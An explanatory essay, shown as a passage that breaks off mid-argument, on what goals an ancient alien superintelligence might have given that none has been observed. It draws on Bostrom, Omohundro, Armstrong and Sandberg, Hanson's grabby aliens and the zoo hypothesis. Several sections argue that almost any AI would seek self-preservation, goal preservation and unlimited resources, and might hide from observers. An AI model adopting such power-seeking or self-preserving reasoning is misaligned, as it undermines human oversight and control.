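# What an old alien superintelligence might want, given that we have seen no sign of one

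## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

A superintelligence is an artificial agent far better than humans at nearly every cognitive task, including planning and engineering. Philosophers and computer scientists mostly discuss superintelligences that people might build. But the Milky Way holds planets much older than Earth, and if a civilisation on one of them built such an agent long ago, the agent could by now have reached many other stars. Astronomers have found no accepted trace of extraterrestrial technology ("the silence"). The question of what the agent might want, if it exists and nobody has seen it, involves both the theory of artificial agents and SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Nobody has evidence that such an agent exists, so people who discuss its goals assume that it does in order to see what would follow.

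### The question on LessWrong

Coacher (2016) raised this question in *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy*, a post on LessWrong, an internet forum on rationality and artificial intelligence. Coacher is a pseudonym, and the post, dated 26 February 2016, is only a few lines long. Coacher asked readers to assume that intelligent life older than humanity exists in our galaxy and has created a self-modifying superintelligence, one that can rewrite its own program. The question was which values or goals that superintelligence could plausibly have, given that we have no evidence of it.

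Coacher gave three examples of what the agent might value: non-interference with nature ("some kind of hippie AI"), camouflage or stealth for its own defence, or only the extermination of its creators. The first two ideas are older than the post. Aaronson, in *Once we can see them, it's too late*, counts self-defence and a "cosmic Prime Directive", a rule against meddling with younger civilisations, among the traditional explanations of why we see no aliens. Coacher instead assumes that a single artificial agent exists and asks what its goals might be.

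That premise matters because it is easy to confuse the question of which goals are likely if the agent exists and remains unseen with the question of whether it exists at all. Suppose a landlord mentions a tenant upstairs, but the neighbour below has never heard a footstep. If the neighbour believes the landlord, she will wonder whether the tenant is quiet, works nights or is away. If she doubts him, she will treat the silence as a reason to think the flat is empty. She reasons sensibly in both cases, but she is working out different conditional probabilities under Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities on new evidence.

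The replies on LessWrong mix the question of whether such an agent exists with the question of what it wants. One commenter addressed its goals, reasoning that if the agent exists and we have no evidence of it, it is more likely to be hiding deliberately than going about its business while we look hard and miss it. Another objected that people were "rather cheeky" to assume that we could detect a superintelligence, and compared it to the money in a stranger's wallet, which is there whether or not anyone else can see it. A third replied that absence of observed evidence is still evidence of absence, and that its strength depends on how likely we would be to see something if the agent were real. This is correct, and it bears mainly on whether the agent exists.

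The best-known argument about whether an alien superintelligence exists comes from a 1998 essay by the economist Robin Hanson, which LessWrong's *Great Filter* quotes at length. Space near us seems dead, so any given piece of dead matter must have a tiny chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. Almost nothing, then, must get past one or more of the steps between lifeless chemistry and a spreading civilisation, and Hanson calls these steps the Great Filter. If he is right, agents that expand visibly are very rare. His argument has much less force against agents that stay at home, since a galaxy with a few of them would look dead too.

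Coacher encountered this difference a few days after his own post. *AI as a resolution to the Fermi Paradox* (Raiden, 2016) had suggested that we see nobody because unstable AIs destroy both their makers and themselves. Coacher answered that such an AI would have to kill its creators efficiently, fail to spread, and do both nearly every time any civilisation built one. A general explanation of the silence has to hold in nearly every case, so a goal that explains the silence poorly can still be a fair description of what a single quiet agent wants.

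### Goals and intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with a final goal, as a person may want a train ticket to see a friend. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper that defends two theses, is the standard treatment of how such goals relate to intelligence.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal. Bostrom illustrates it with an artificial mind whose sole fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, to calculate the decimal places of pi, or to make as many paperclips as it can. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. That skill can serve any goal, so a very capable sand-counter involves no contradiction.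 Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* argues for a narrower claim, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist in our universe, both as theoretical constructions too impractical to build and as physically possible machines.

Bostrom has several replies to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is really worth wanting and come to want it. On David Hume's view of motivation, beliefs never lead anyone to act without some existing desire, so no discovery could by itself replace an agent's goals. The thesis does not depend on Hume's view, because an agent might have desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might plan superbly but lack whatever faculty grasps moral facts. Bostrom uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares in the normal way about his future pains, except those that will fall on a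 Tuesday. One may well call this man irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and planning ability determines what an agent can do to the world.

Bostrom grants that the orthogonality thesis has limits. A very simple mind may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and a self-modifying mind with an urgent wish to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is also about what is possible, not how often civilisations would build superintelligences that count grains of sand. Bostrom adds that putting a chosen goal into a superintelligence might be hard even for people who knew how to build one. We therefore can't infer from the agent's great age and ability, or from the orthogonality thesis alone, whether it has grown wise, gentle or contemplative.

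Evolution lets us guess a little more about the motives of biological aliens than about those of artificial ones. A creature that evolved will probably have motives connected with food, injury, rivals or offspring. An artificial agent need not have any of these, which is why Bostrom thinks an AI could be much less like us in its motives than its alien makers were. In The Conversation's *Why extraterrestrial intelligence is more likely to be artificial than biological*, the astronomer Martin Rees similarly asks how we would know a superintelligent sender's intention even if we could decode its radio message.

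Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, makes the problem approachable. It is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, because certain things are useful for almost any purpose. One of these is survival. A machine that wants only more digits of pi has a reason to protect itself, even if it doesn't value its own existence, because it will produce more digits if it keeps running. The sand-counter has the same reason until the count is done. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He credits the underlying idea to two 2008 papers by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who wrote of "basic drives". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and he points out that most people have a good instrumental reason to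 file a tax return without feeling any urge to do it.

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would do. If its designers were competent, it will pursue the goal they intended. If they copied it from a living brain, it may have inherited the original's motives. And if we know neither the designers nor the original, we can still ask which instrumental goals nearly any agent would have. We know nothing about who built an alien machine or how, so only the third method is available, and most arguments about the machine's behaviour rest on it. Bostrom acknowledges that we can use this method to predict what kinds of thing an agent will find useful, but not its particular actions, especially when the agent is cleverer than the person making the prediction.

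The reverse inference, from behaviour to goals, is weaker still. An agent that leaves no visible mark might be protecting wildlife or hiding from an enemy, as in Coacher's first two examples, and the two would look alike from a distance. It might also have finished what it set out to do. A bounded goal, such as counting the sand on one island, is one that can be completed or for which extra resources soon make little difference. An open-ended goal, such as calculating pi, has no point of completion, and more resources always serve it better. Which kind of goal the agent has matters a good deal, and we can't infer it from the agent's intelligence.

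### Age and distance

If someone had switched the agent on last century, we wouldn't need to explain why we haven't seen it. Light from the far side of the galaxy takes tens of thousands of years to reach us, and the agent would have had no time to do anything large. A LessWrong commenter called a recent origin the most obvious possibility and also the least likely, and simple arithmetic shows why it is unlikely.

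The disc of the Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across. At 1% of the speed of light a spacecraft would need 10 million years to cross it, and at 10% it would need 1 million. The galaxy is about 10 billion years old, so even the slower crossing takes only a thousandth of its age. (Another commenter, replying to the first, guessed that "mere thousands of years" would be enough to colonise the galaxy. That cannot be right, as light itself needs 100,000, but the millions that the same reply gave as an alternative are about right.)

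The usual proposal for settling a galaxy is a self-replicating probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from material it finds where it arrives and sends the copies on. Suppose that each hop covers 10 light years, so that 10,000 hops span the disc, and that the probes travel at 1% of light speed. Each hop then takes 1,000 years, and the whole crossing would take 10 million years without stops. If each probe needs another 1,000 years to make its copies, the crossing takes 20 million years. With stops of 10,000 years it takes 110 million, still just over 1% of the galaxy's age.

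Slower ships do not change this conclusion much. Michael Hart argued in the 1970s that settlement could be quick by astronomical standards. According to Centauri Dreams, a website on interstellar travel, Frank Tipler argued in 1980 that self-replicating probes at current spacecraft speeds could colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years. But a probe would have to average about 100 kilometres a second to cross 100,000 light years in that time, and Voyager 1 is leaving the Solar System at only 17. At Voyager's speed, the crossing would take roughly 1.8 billion years.

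By coincidence, that is also the head start an older civilisation might have had. According to work by the astronomer Charles Lineweaver, summarised in Centauri Dreams (2012), Earth-like planets in the part of the galaxy suited to life are on average 1.8 billion years older than ours. We have only one example of how long a planet takes to produce a civilisation. But if other planets needed about as long as Earth did, the typical older civilisation could have built its superintelligence well over a billion years ago. At 1% of light speed, 1.8 billion years is enough time to cross the galaxy 180 times.

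The Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, is the tension between these numbers, which give civilisations many places and a long time in which to arise, and the absence of any sign of one. Centauri Dreams' *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2022) gives its usual form. Civilisations could have arisen billions of years ago and spread through the galaxy, so why don't we see them, and why haven't they come here? It is a paradox only in the loose sense that four assumptions cannot comfortably all be true: that technological civilisations arise elsewhere, that some of them or their machines last, that some of those spread or build on a large scale, and that we would notice if they did. Many writers reject the first or the second. Coacher's question grants both for the sake of argument, so the explanation for the silence must lie in the agent's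 goals, our ability to observe, or both.

### Why energy use shows

It is reasonable to doubt that we would notice an alien message. A beacon might already be in our telescope records, in a form that no one has recognised. This doubt applies less to energy, because an agent has much less choice about giving off energy than about sending messages.

A computer, a factory or a living body takes in energy in a useful form and eventually turns it into heat. If the heat stayed inside, the temperature would climb until the machine failed, so a machine that runs for a long time must shed heat as fast as it takes in power. In space there is no air or water to carry the heat away, so machines ordinarily lose it by radiating it. At the temperatures at which most machinery works, they radiate this waste heat as infrared light. Waste heat is a technosignature, an observable effect of technology, and machines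 give it off whether or not their builders want to be found.

The standard worked case is a Dyson shell, after the physicist Freeman Dyson: a structure, more realistically a dense swarm of separate collectors, that surrounds a star and captures all its light. Put one around the Sun at Earth's distance. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and by the time this power has spread over a sphere of that radius it amounts to 1,361 watts on each square metre. The shell absorbs all of it. Heat that the inner surface radiates inward only lands on the shell again, so in the long run each square metre of the outer surface must send 1,361 watts out into space. A perfectly black surface at temperature *T* radiates σ*T*⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is a constant of nature equal to 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. Setting the two equal gives

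*T* = (1,361 / 5.67 × 10⁻⁸)^¼ ≈ 394 K,

or about 120 °C. An object that warm shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 7 micrometres. The Sun's light peaks near 0.5 micrometres, in the visible range. From another star, then, the Sun would have gone dark to the eye, and in its place there would be an infrared source of exactly the same total power.

A bigger shell is cooler because the same power leaves through a larger surface. Its temperature is inversely proportional to the square root of its radius. At ten times Earth's distance from the Sun, it would be about 125 K. Cooling it to 10 K would require a radius about 1,550 times Earth's distance, and it would still give off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, only at longer wavelengths. More efficient machines would not reduce this heat either, because they do more computation with each watt but still release it all as heat.

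There are ways around this, though they have drawbacks. An agent could store energy instead of using it, until it ran out of storage, or it could send its waste energy out in a narrow beam that happened to miss us. The simplest way is to use little energy. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts, which is one part in 19 trillion of the Sun's output, and a machine using that much power in orbit around a distant star would add nothing measurable to the star's light. One of the LessWrong replies describes a hypothetical agent of this kind, made up of a few hundred copies of one small, efficient computer, each around a different star, and adds that there could be one around our own Sun without our noticing.

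## The case that it would use every resource it can reach

A machine that frugal would escape our notice, but there is a strong case that a superintelligence would not stay frugal. Matter and energy help with almost any goal, the galaxy is full of both, and an advanced agent could reach them with little effort. If so, an agent active for a billion years should have visibly changed the sky or arrived here, and people who accept the argument usually conclude that no such agent exists near us.

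### Why almost any goal calls for resources

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argues that a system that improves itself will come to behave much like the rational agent of economics. Omohundro says its tendencies will include acquiring resources and using them efficiently, unless someone deliberately counteracts them. The machine that calculates pi could use more matter to build more computers and more energy to run them for longer.

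In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with no rivals and a use for unlimited resources would send self-replicating probes in all directions. Its territory would grow as a rough sphere until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach.

One might expect an agent to ignore places it doesn't care about. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model to show why it often wouldn't. They divide the universe into *n* regions and let the agent value the whole as the sum of what it values in each:

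*U*(*s*) = *U*₁(*s*₁) + *U*₂(*s*₂) + … + *U*ₙ(*s*ₙ),

where *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*. The agent is indifferent to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same number whatever happens there. It can still act in that region, spend resources and get resources back. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it needs some resources to begin with but has no permanent cost and yields something new, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They show that an agent can add a cheap lunch in a region to which it is indifferent, using only resources that it had left idle, and do no worse by its own standards. If the proceeds allow a better plan in some other region, it does better.

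This result shows only that taking resources does not harm the agent. Taking them is worthwhile only if the agent still has a use for them. A machine that has finished counting its sand gains nothing from another star, and in the model it could just as well leave the star as take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also acknowledge that real space does not divide into independent regions. But they do answer the idea that an agent will spare a place simply because it has no interest in it, since indifference gives it no reason to hold back.

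### Probes that copy themselves

Hart argued in 1975 that civilisations capable of interstellar travel probably do not exist, because their settlers would have had ample time to reach Earth and there are no aliens here. Tipler replaced the settlers with self-replicating probes. The builders have to make only the first probe, whether they want to reach a hundred stars or all of them.

Copying also makes it easy to produce enough probes. If every probe builds two more and then stays where it is, each generation is twice as large as the last, and 38 doublings give more than 250 billion probes, roughly one for each star in the Milky Way. The time it takes to settle the galaxy therefore depends mostly on the distances between stars.

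Carl Sagan and William Newman replied that machines which copy themselves without restraint could infect the whole galaxy, and that a wise civilisation might refuse to build them. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, acknowledges the danger but thinks copying should be controlled rather than avoided. In his scheme, each probe leads to only two or three others, and the civilisation that launched them can shut any of them down. He imagines a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1% of light speed, with 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy. One launch a year for 10,000 years would cover the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. Limiting copying would slow expansion, but an agent with a billion years to spare could accept the delay.

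### What it would cost to leave the galaxy

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculate what it would take to send probes to every galaxy the probes could ever reach. They use "exploratory engineering", assuming only machines that known physics allows and that people could plausibly build one day. Their main assumption is that engineers can eventually do anything nature does. An acorn weighs about a gram and builds a large solar-powered structure out of soil and air, so they allow 30 grams for a device that can land on an asteroid and start building. Their cautious upper limit is 500 tonnes, based on a self-replicating probe that Robert Freitas designed in 1980.

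The energy comes from a Dyson swarm, the loose version of the shell described earlier. Robots on Mercury start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the power to dig up the planet and turn it into orbiting collectors. The collectors beam back more power, which speeds up the digging. If material takes five years to become a working collector, the robots use up Mercury in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

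Fixed launchers such as magnetic guns then fire the probes. Each probe has to carry fuel for braking, because nobody is waiting at the other end to catch it, and this fuel makes up most of its mass. Armstrong and Sandberg work out three versions:

| Braking rocket | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass at launch | Galaxies in reach | Probes per galaxy | Time to gather the energy, 30 g device | The same, 500 t device |
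|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 t | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |

The six hours in the title are easy to check. A 15-tonne probe at 80% of light speed has a kinetic energy of about 9 × 10²⁰ joules, and 1.52 billion of them have 1.37 × 10³⁰. The Sun gives off that much in an hour. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that the swarm turns a third of the sunlight into useful power and that the launchers waste half of that, so launching all the probes takes six hours of the Sun's output.

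Armstrong and Sandberg name the efficiency of the rockets and the dust between galaxies as the weakest points of the design. The number of probes needed for one to get through rises exponentially with the density of the dust. At 99% of light speed, the most distant targets need about 31 probes each. With ten times as much dust, each would need 31 to the tenth power, or several hundred trillion. Armstrong and Sandberg concede that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our local group of galaxies. It would matter much less to an agent that wanted only the Milky Way, because its probes could travel slowly.

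The same calculation can be run backwards to count the galaxies from which a civilisation could have reached us by now. There are 2.6 million if it set out two billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million if it set out five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light. The argument that began with Hart therefore covers far more than our own galaxy, and anyone who explains the lack of visitors by saying that civilisations are rare has to assume they are correspondingly rarer.

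Several of the motives for expansion that Armstrong and Sandberg list depend on a divided society, in which enthusiasts want to leave and dissidents want to escape. A single superintelligence has no factions, but two of the motives still apply to it. Spreading out protects it from local disasters such as a nearby supernova, and taking territory early prevents future rivals from using that territory against it. It might therefore put a guard in each distant galaxy even if it had no desire for the galaxies themselves.

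A guard could be hard to see, though. Armstrong and Sandberg think probes could enter the Milky Way, enclose one star or set up small collectors in a dozen systems, and from there reach every other star without our noticing. They judge that taking the universe discreetly would be only slightly harder than taking it openly. Because expansion takes few resources, an old agent is more likely to have spread, but we can't assume we would see the result.

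### The model of loud aliens

Robin Hanson, who proposed the Great Filter, later worked with Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson on a three-parameter model of visible civilisations. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), they call a civilisation "grabby" if it expands at a steady speed, clearly changes the look of the space it takes, and never dies out unless another grabby civilisation displaces it. They call all others "quiet".

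The first is a power, *n*, which describes how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time. If life must pass *n* hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of passing them all by time *T* is proportional to *T*ⁿ. If *n* is 6, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Hanson and his co-authors estimate *n* from Earth's history. On a planet that succeeds, the *n* steps and the time left after them tend to take equal shares of the habitable period. Earth's habitable period is about 5.4 billion years, of which about 1.1 billion remain, which gives an estimate of 3.9 steps. Life took about 0.4 billion years to appear, and treating that as one step gives 12.5. After correcting for the size of galaxies and the growth of the universe, they settle on 6 as a cautious middle value and 3 to 12 as the plausible range.

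The second parameter is a timescale that sets how often grabby civilisations begin. Humanity might become one within about ten million years, so Hanson and colleagues treat the present, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, as a random draw from the dates at which such civilisations start. They think this holds even if our descendants never expand, much as you can estimate a planet's gravity without jumping if you know how high you could jump.

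The third is the speed of expansion. If the universe were not expanding, the light from a grabby civilisation that started a billion light years away and spread at half the speed of light would reach us after one billion years and its frontier after two, so we could watch it grow for a billion years. At 90% of light speed, the frontier would arrive only 110 million years after the light. Fast expanders therefore leave few places from which anyone can see them coming, and nobody new evolves in the places they have taken. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because observers can exist only in some situations. Since we see no region taken over by such a civilisation, speeds below about a third of light speed are very unlikely under the model.

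With these values, Hanson and his co-authors estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50% of the universe by volume, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Hanson and his co-authors count it in the model's favour that it explains why humans appeared so early. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, and if their planets are suitable for life, most civilisations ought to arise long after ours, unless grabby civilisations fill the universe first and leave no room for them. Our early arrival needs less explaining if planets around small stars don't stay habitable for that long. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years and *n* is 6, humans are somewhere in the first tenth of arrivals, which is not much of a coincidence.

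The model implies that, if grabby civilisations grow out of quiet ones, we should expect another civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if there are more than 10,000 quiet ones for each grabby one. To expect one to be active now, the ratio must exceed 10 million, assuming each lasts a million years. Coacher's superintelligence has no such lifespan, so the first figure is the relevant one. Both figures assume expansion at light speed, and at half that speed the first falls by a factor of eight. Anyone who thinks a fair share of civilisations go on to expand should therefore doubt that the Milky Way has ever held another, quiet or not.

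"Grabby" civilizations are visible by definition, so the model is not evidence that expanders would be visible. Hanson and colleagues also consider expanders whose territory looks only subtly different from unclaimed space. In that case, we could no longer estimate their speed from the fact that we see none, though astronomers might look for the faint circular borders of their territory. The rest of the model still holds as long as we would notice if we were inside such a territory. If we could live in one without knowing it, the date when we appeared would no longer be a fair sample from unclaimed places, and the estimate of how often expanders arise would fail too.

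Their reason for expecting expansion also fits a society better than a single machine. They point out that on Earth, species, cultures and organisations compete, and the ones that spread into new territory come to predominate whatever their individual motives. But selection needs variety, and a superintelligence whose copies all share one goal and act together offers very little. The case for its expansion must therefore rest on the argument from useful resources.

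Hart, Tipler and Hanson's group therefore conclude from the silence that there is no expanding agent within reach, since one would have arrived or shown itself. On their view, the silence doesn't show whether alien goals are modest. Ivliev reaches much the same conclusion even though he expects expansion to be quiet, because he thinks old probes should have left traces in or near the Solar System. His argument is less convincing, since a 10-kilogram machine on an asteroid is far easier to miss than a darkened star. Anyone who keeps Coacher's assumption that the agent exists has to conclude instead that its goal doesn't require all those resources, or that it has taken them in a way we can't see.

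### Whether "useful" means "take all of it"

An agent with an open-ended goal has a strong reason to send probes to other stars, because it could gain far more energy than it spends. In Armstrong and Sandberg's fusion design, launching two probes gives a good chance that one arrives. If that probe finds a star like the Sun and builds a similar swarm of solar collectors, the swarm recovers the energy of both launches in about 28 millionths of a second, and the star keeps shining for billions of years. Even if the launches took a million times more energy than estimated, the swarm would recover it in about 28 seconds.

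This assumes that the agent values what happens around the distant star. Lane, in *Self-Preservation and Information*, accepts that an alien civilisation would seek survival and resources but denies that it would settle widely. Moving useful quantities of material between stars takes more resources than producing the same things at home, and he thinks an advanced civilisation could meet its needs by recycling and by mining around its own star. Only information would be worth fetching, because it weighs almost nothing. Lane has a good point about an agent that wants goods delivered, but it doesn't apply to one that wants as many paperclips as possible, since a paperclip made 1,000 light years away counts as much as one made at home. Whether the agent expands could therefore depend on whether its goal specifies a location, which its builders may hardly have thought about.

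Philosophers have also attacked the idea that resources are useful for almost any goal. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a rational agent with randomly chosen desires would tend to do. He found that it would tend to leave less to chance, preserve its own desires, and prefer choices that leave more options open later. He found no general tendency to acquire resources or protect itself. An agent with random desires is as likely to want a star left burning as dismantled, and if it has no further plans for the energy, the energy gives it no reason to prefer either.

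One reply is that real builders don't pick a machine's desires at random. They make machines to do things, and most things people want done take matter and energy. The other reply uses Gallow's own third tendency, because an agent with a probe at every star has more choices than an agent with one star. But this supports controlling resources more than using them, since turning a star into paperclips rules out its other uses. An agent that valued its options might control the whole galaxy with probes and leave it looking untouched. But every unused star radiates energy that is then lost, which matters to an agent that always has a use for more energy now.

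In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may predict little, because we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks it predicts more for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An old superintelligence alone in its galaxy would be a very clear example, so his criticism weakens the case here less than it weakens predictions about machines that live among strong competitors. His argument doesn't address an agent whose goal can be completed, though such an agent might still use a few resources for backups, as the section on agents that need little discusses.

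### Whether we could be living in a gap

Even a determined expansion might miss some places. The physicist Geoffrey Landis proposed in the 1990s that settlement could spread by percolation, the way water moves through porous rock. In his model, colonies can reach only their near neighbours, and only some send out more ships. Settlement eventually dies out if too few colonies do so. Above a certain threshold it continues forever, but leaves empty pockets surrounded by colonies that send no ships. On a cubic grid, where each site has six neighbours, that threshold is about 31% of colonies.

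The size of the gaps depends heavily on the percentage of colonies that send ships. A star stays empty if all six of its neighbours decline to send any. If a third of colonies send ships, this happens to about 9% of stars, and some larger pockets stay empty too. At 90% it happens to one star in a million, and at 99% to fewer than one in the galaxy. Landis assumed that colonies would develop different cultures and decide for themselves. Copies of one superintelligence would mostly decide alike, so probably nearly all of them would keep expanding or nearly all would stop. The limit on range is doubtful too, because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly straight to their targets instead of hopping between neighbours.

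In *Exploring Fermi's Paradox Using an Intragalactic Colonization Model*, Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer (2024) also found gaps, using a different method. They simulated 200 habitable planets scattered over a flat disc, with equations for each planet's population, environment and technology. A planet with enough people and technology sends a colony to its nearest neighbour. When two civilisations wanted the same planet, they used a simple model of warfare to determine the winner. Some civilisations collapsed and others came to dominate the disc, but to the researchers' surprise, even the dominant ones left large gaps where small civilisations survived. Expansion stopped because planets had used up their colonisation attempts, had no neighbours close enough, or kept founding colonies on worlds where the colonists died.

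All three causes apply better to living settlers than to machines. A probe that builds from asteroids can use almost any star with planets or rubble around it, and it can try again after a failure. Two hundred points on a disc also leave much wider gaps between them than the galaxy's 250 billion stars do.

The Sun would also drift out of a gap between colonies over time. It moves at about 20 kilometres a second relative to the stars around it, or nearly 70 light years in a million years. Over a billion years it has had many different neighbours, and to remain unvisited it would have had to avoid an active colony among all of them. A gap would also explain only why nobody is here. We could still see beyond it, and if the agent had enclosed the stars there, their waste heat would reach us from every direction.

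## The case that it would leave other life alone

An agent that controlled the rest of the galaxy might have left a gap around the Sun on purpose. The astronomer John Ball suggested this about alien civilisations in general in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973). He wrote that intelligent life may be almost everywhere, and that it may not interact with us because it has set us aside in a kind of wilderness area or zoo. According to Centauri Dreams' *Life Elsewhere?* (2024), the novelist Olaf Stapledon had already imagined in *Star Maker* (1937) races that watch others without interfering.

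Ball argued by analogy with Earth, where people set up nature reserves and deliberately leave some isolated peoples uncontacted. IFLScience quotes his view that in a perfect zoo the animals don't know they have keepers. He also thought we need consider only the most advanced civilisations, since they would destroy, tame or absorb the rest and be more or less in control. This makes his idea easy to apply to a single old superintelligence. *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* (Nielsen, 2015) quotes Ball's prediction that we shall never find the keepers, because they don't want to be found and have the technology to ensure it.

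### Three goals that would spare Earth

An agent might leave other worlds alone for their own sake, because it learns more that way, or because it does not care about them at all. *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?* (Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman, 2011) distinguishes preservationists, who protect an ecosystem for the ecosystem's benefit, from conservationists, who protect it for their own benefit. An agent with non-interference as a final goal is a preservationist, and would keep away from Earth even if it had nothing to gain by doing so.

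An alien superintelligence that wants information would want to preserve other life. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) lists several variants that Ball considered: a strictly forbidden planet, a few discreet scientists, occasional dabbling, and a whole planet used as a laboratory. In all of them the aliens are after knowledge, and Earth would be an obvious place to look for it. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (de Magalhães, 2015) points out that oxygen, water and methane in Earth's atmosphere have revealed the presence of life for more than 2 billion years, so any civilisation slightly ahead of ours would probably have known about us long enough to get here. One commenter on *If there IS alien super-inteligence in our own galaxy* suggested that we might be an experiment that gives the best results when nobody interferes.

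An agent that left us alone only to study us would have no further reason to spare us once it had learned enough, or if it could learn more by interfering. It might also scan the planet once, take it apart and run the rest of the experiment on a computer, unless observing the real planet took fewer resources than simulating it.

De Visscher (2020), in *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, describes an indifferent agent. He starts from the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations by multiplying a series of factors (how often stars form, how many have planets, how often life and technology follow, how long they last). He ran it 100,000 times for both biological and artificial intelligence, drawing values at random from wide ranges. In his base case, the Milky Way had at least one detectable artificial intelligence in 48% of runs, only biological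 ones in 16%, and neither in 36%. These percentages depend heavily on how easily life begins. When he used a much more pessimistic range for that factor, about 95% of the simulated galaxies had neither.

De Visscher imagines a machine that began with a mandate to help its makers survive and acquired the further aims of preserving itself and becoming more intelligent. He thinks it would probably consider unrelated biological life "neither a threat nor a resource" and either ignore it or study it. It would not try to hide, but we would fail to notice it because an efficient machine would avoid wasting energy on signals that reach unintended recipients. He also suggests that it might deliberately stay quiet until we build an artificial intelligence of our own, in the hope of finding algorithms it lacks.

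De Visscher's argument about signals is reasonable, but it doesn't extend to heat, because even efficient machines release all the energy they use as heat. His agent also sends out missions to gather physical resources. It may have no use for Earth's life, but it could still use the planet's 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms of rock and metal and the energy of the nearby Sun. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that doesn't care about a region has no reason to hold back from using it. De Visscher's best answer is that the machine would be spread thinly, though he doesn't explain why it would limit itself in this way. If it took one millionth of the light of each star in the Milky Way, it would have the power of 250,000 Suns and no single star would stand out.

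Roudenko and Pierre-Boyer count the small civilisations that survived in their simulation as support for the zoo hypothesis, arguing that the large one had lost interest in taking them over. This stretches Ball's idea a long way, since the large civilisation had become unable to expand further and had not chosen to spare the others.

### How it might come to value non-interference

The simplest reason a superintelligence might leave other life alone is that its makers valued other life and were competent programmers. Baum and colleagues suggest that rapid growth may be as unsustainable across a galaxy as it often is on Earth, so the civilisations that lasted would tend to be those that learned to look after their surroundings. They concede that a civilisation could still expand as fast as sustainability allows, and that it would then use up Earth's resources too. A LessWrong commenter suggested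 that the makers might have worried about dangerous AI and told their machine to suppress it quietly elsewhere, with as little other disruption as possible. Such a machine would leave us alone until we came close to building dangerous AI.

The goal of leaving other life alone would be harder to program than to hold. A machine can only tell whether it has interfered by comparing what happens with what would have happened without it. Over a billion years, almost anything it does makes some difference somewhere, so its makers would have to decide which differences count as interference.

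The agent might instead have taken its values from other minds. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) considers what people could do if they had to build a superintelligence before they knew how to give it human values. As a fallback, they might give it the goal of following the wishes of superintelligences it believes exist elsewhere, which it wouldn't need to contact. In one version, the machine imagines a message appearing to an alien superintelligence and asking for a program to run. It then works out which program the alien would send and runs it.

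The LessWrong commenter who brought up this proposal suggested that an alien civilisation may have tried it long ago, and that its machine came to value the natural development of alien biology, ours included, enough to hide from us. The commenter doesn't explain why the machine would value this, but one possible reason is that most superintelligences presumably trace back to some biological species, and a number of them might care about that species or others like it. A machine that gave weight to the wishes of other superintelligences would then have a reason to let young species develop. If most of the superintelligences it imagined wanted paperclips, it would have a reason not to. Bostrom hopes only for "some reasonable chance" that the alien machines have values somewhat friendly to humans.

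Another version of his proposal shows how little such a preference would need to weigh. Leaving out a negligible term, he gives the machine the utility function

*U* = *U*₁(1 + γ*U*₂),

where *U*₁ measures success at its main goal, say making paperclips, and *U*₂ is the share of alien superintelligences that have built a "cookie", some small and cheap object such as a data file. The machine wants cookies to exist far away, where it cannot make them. The aliens make them in return for some influence over what the machine does at home. Since the two sides cannot communicate, each acts on its prediction of what the other will do, an arrangement known as acausal trade.

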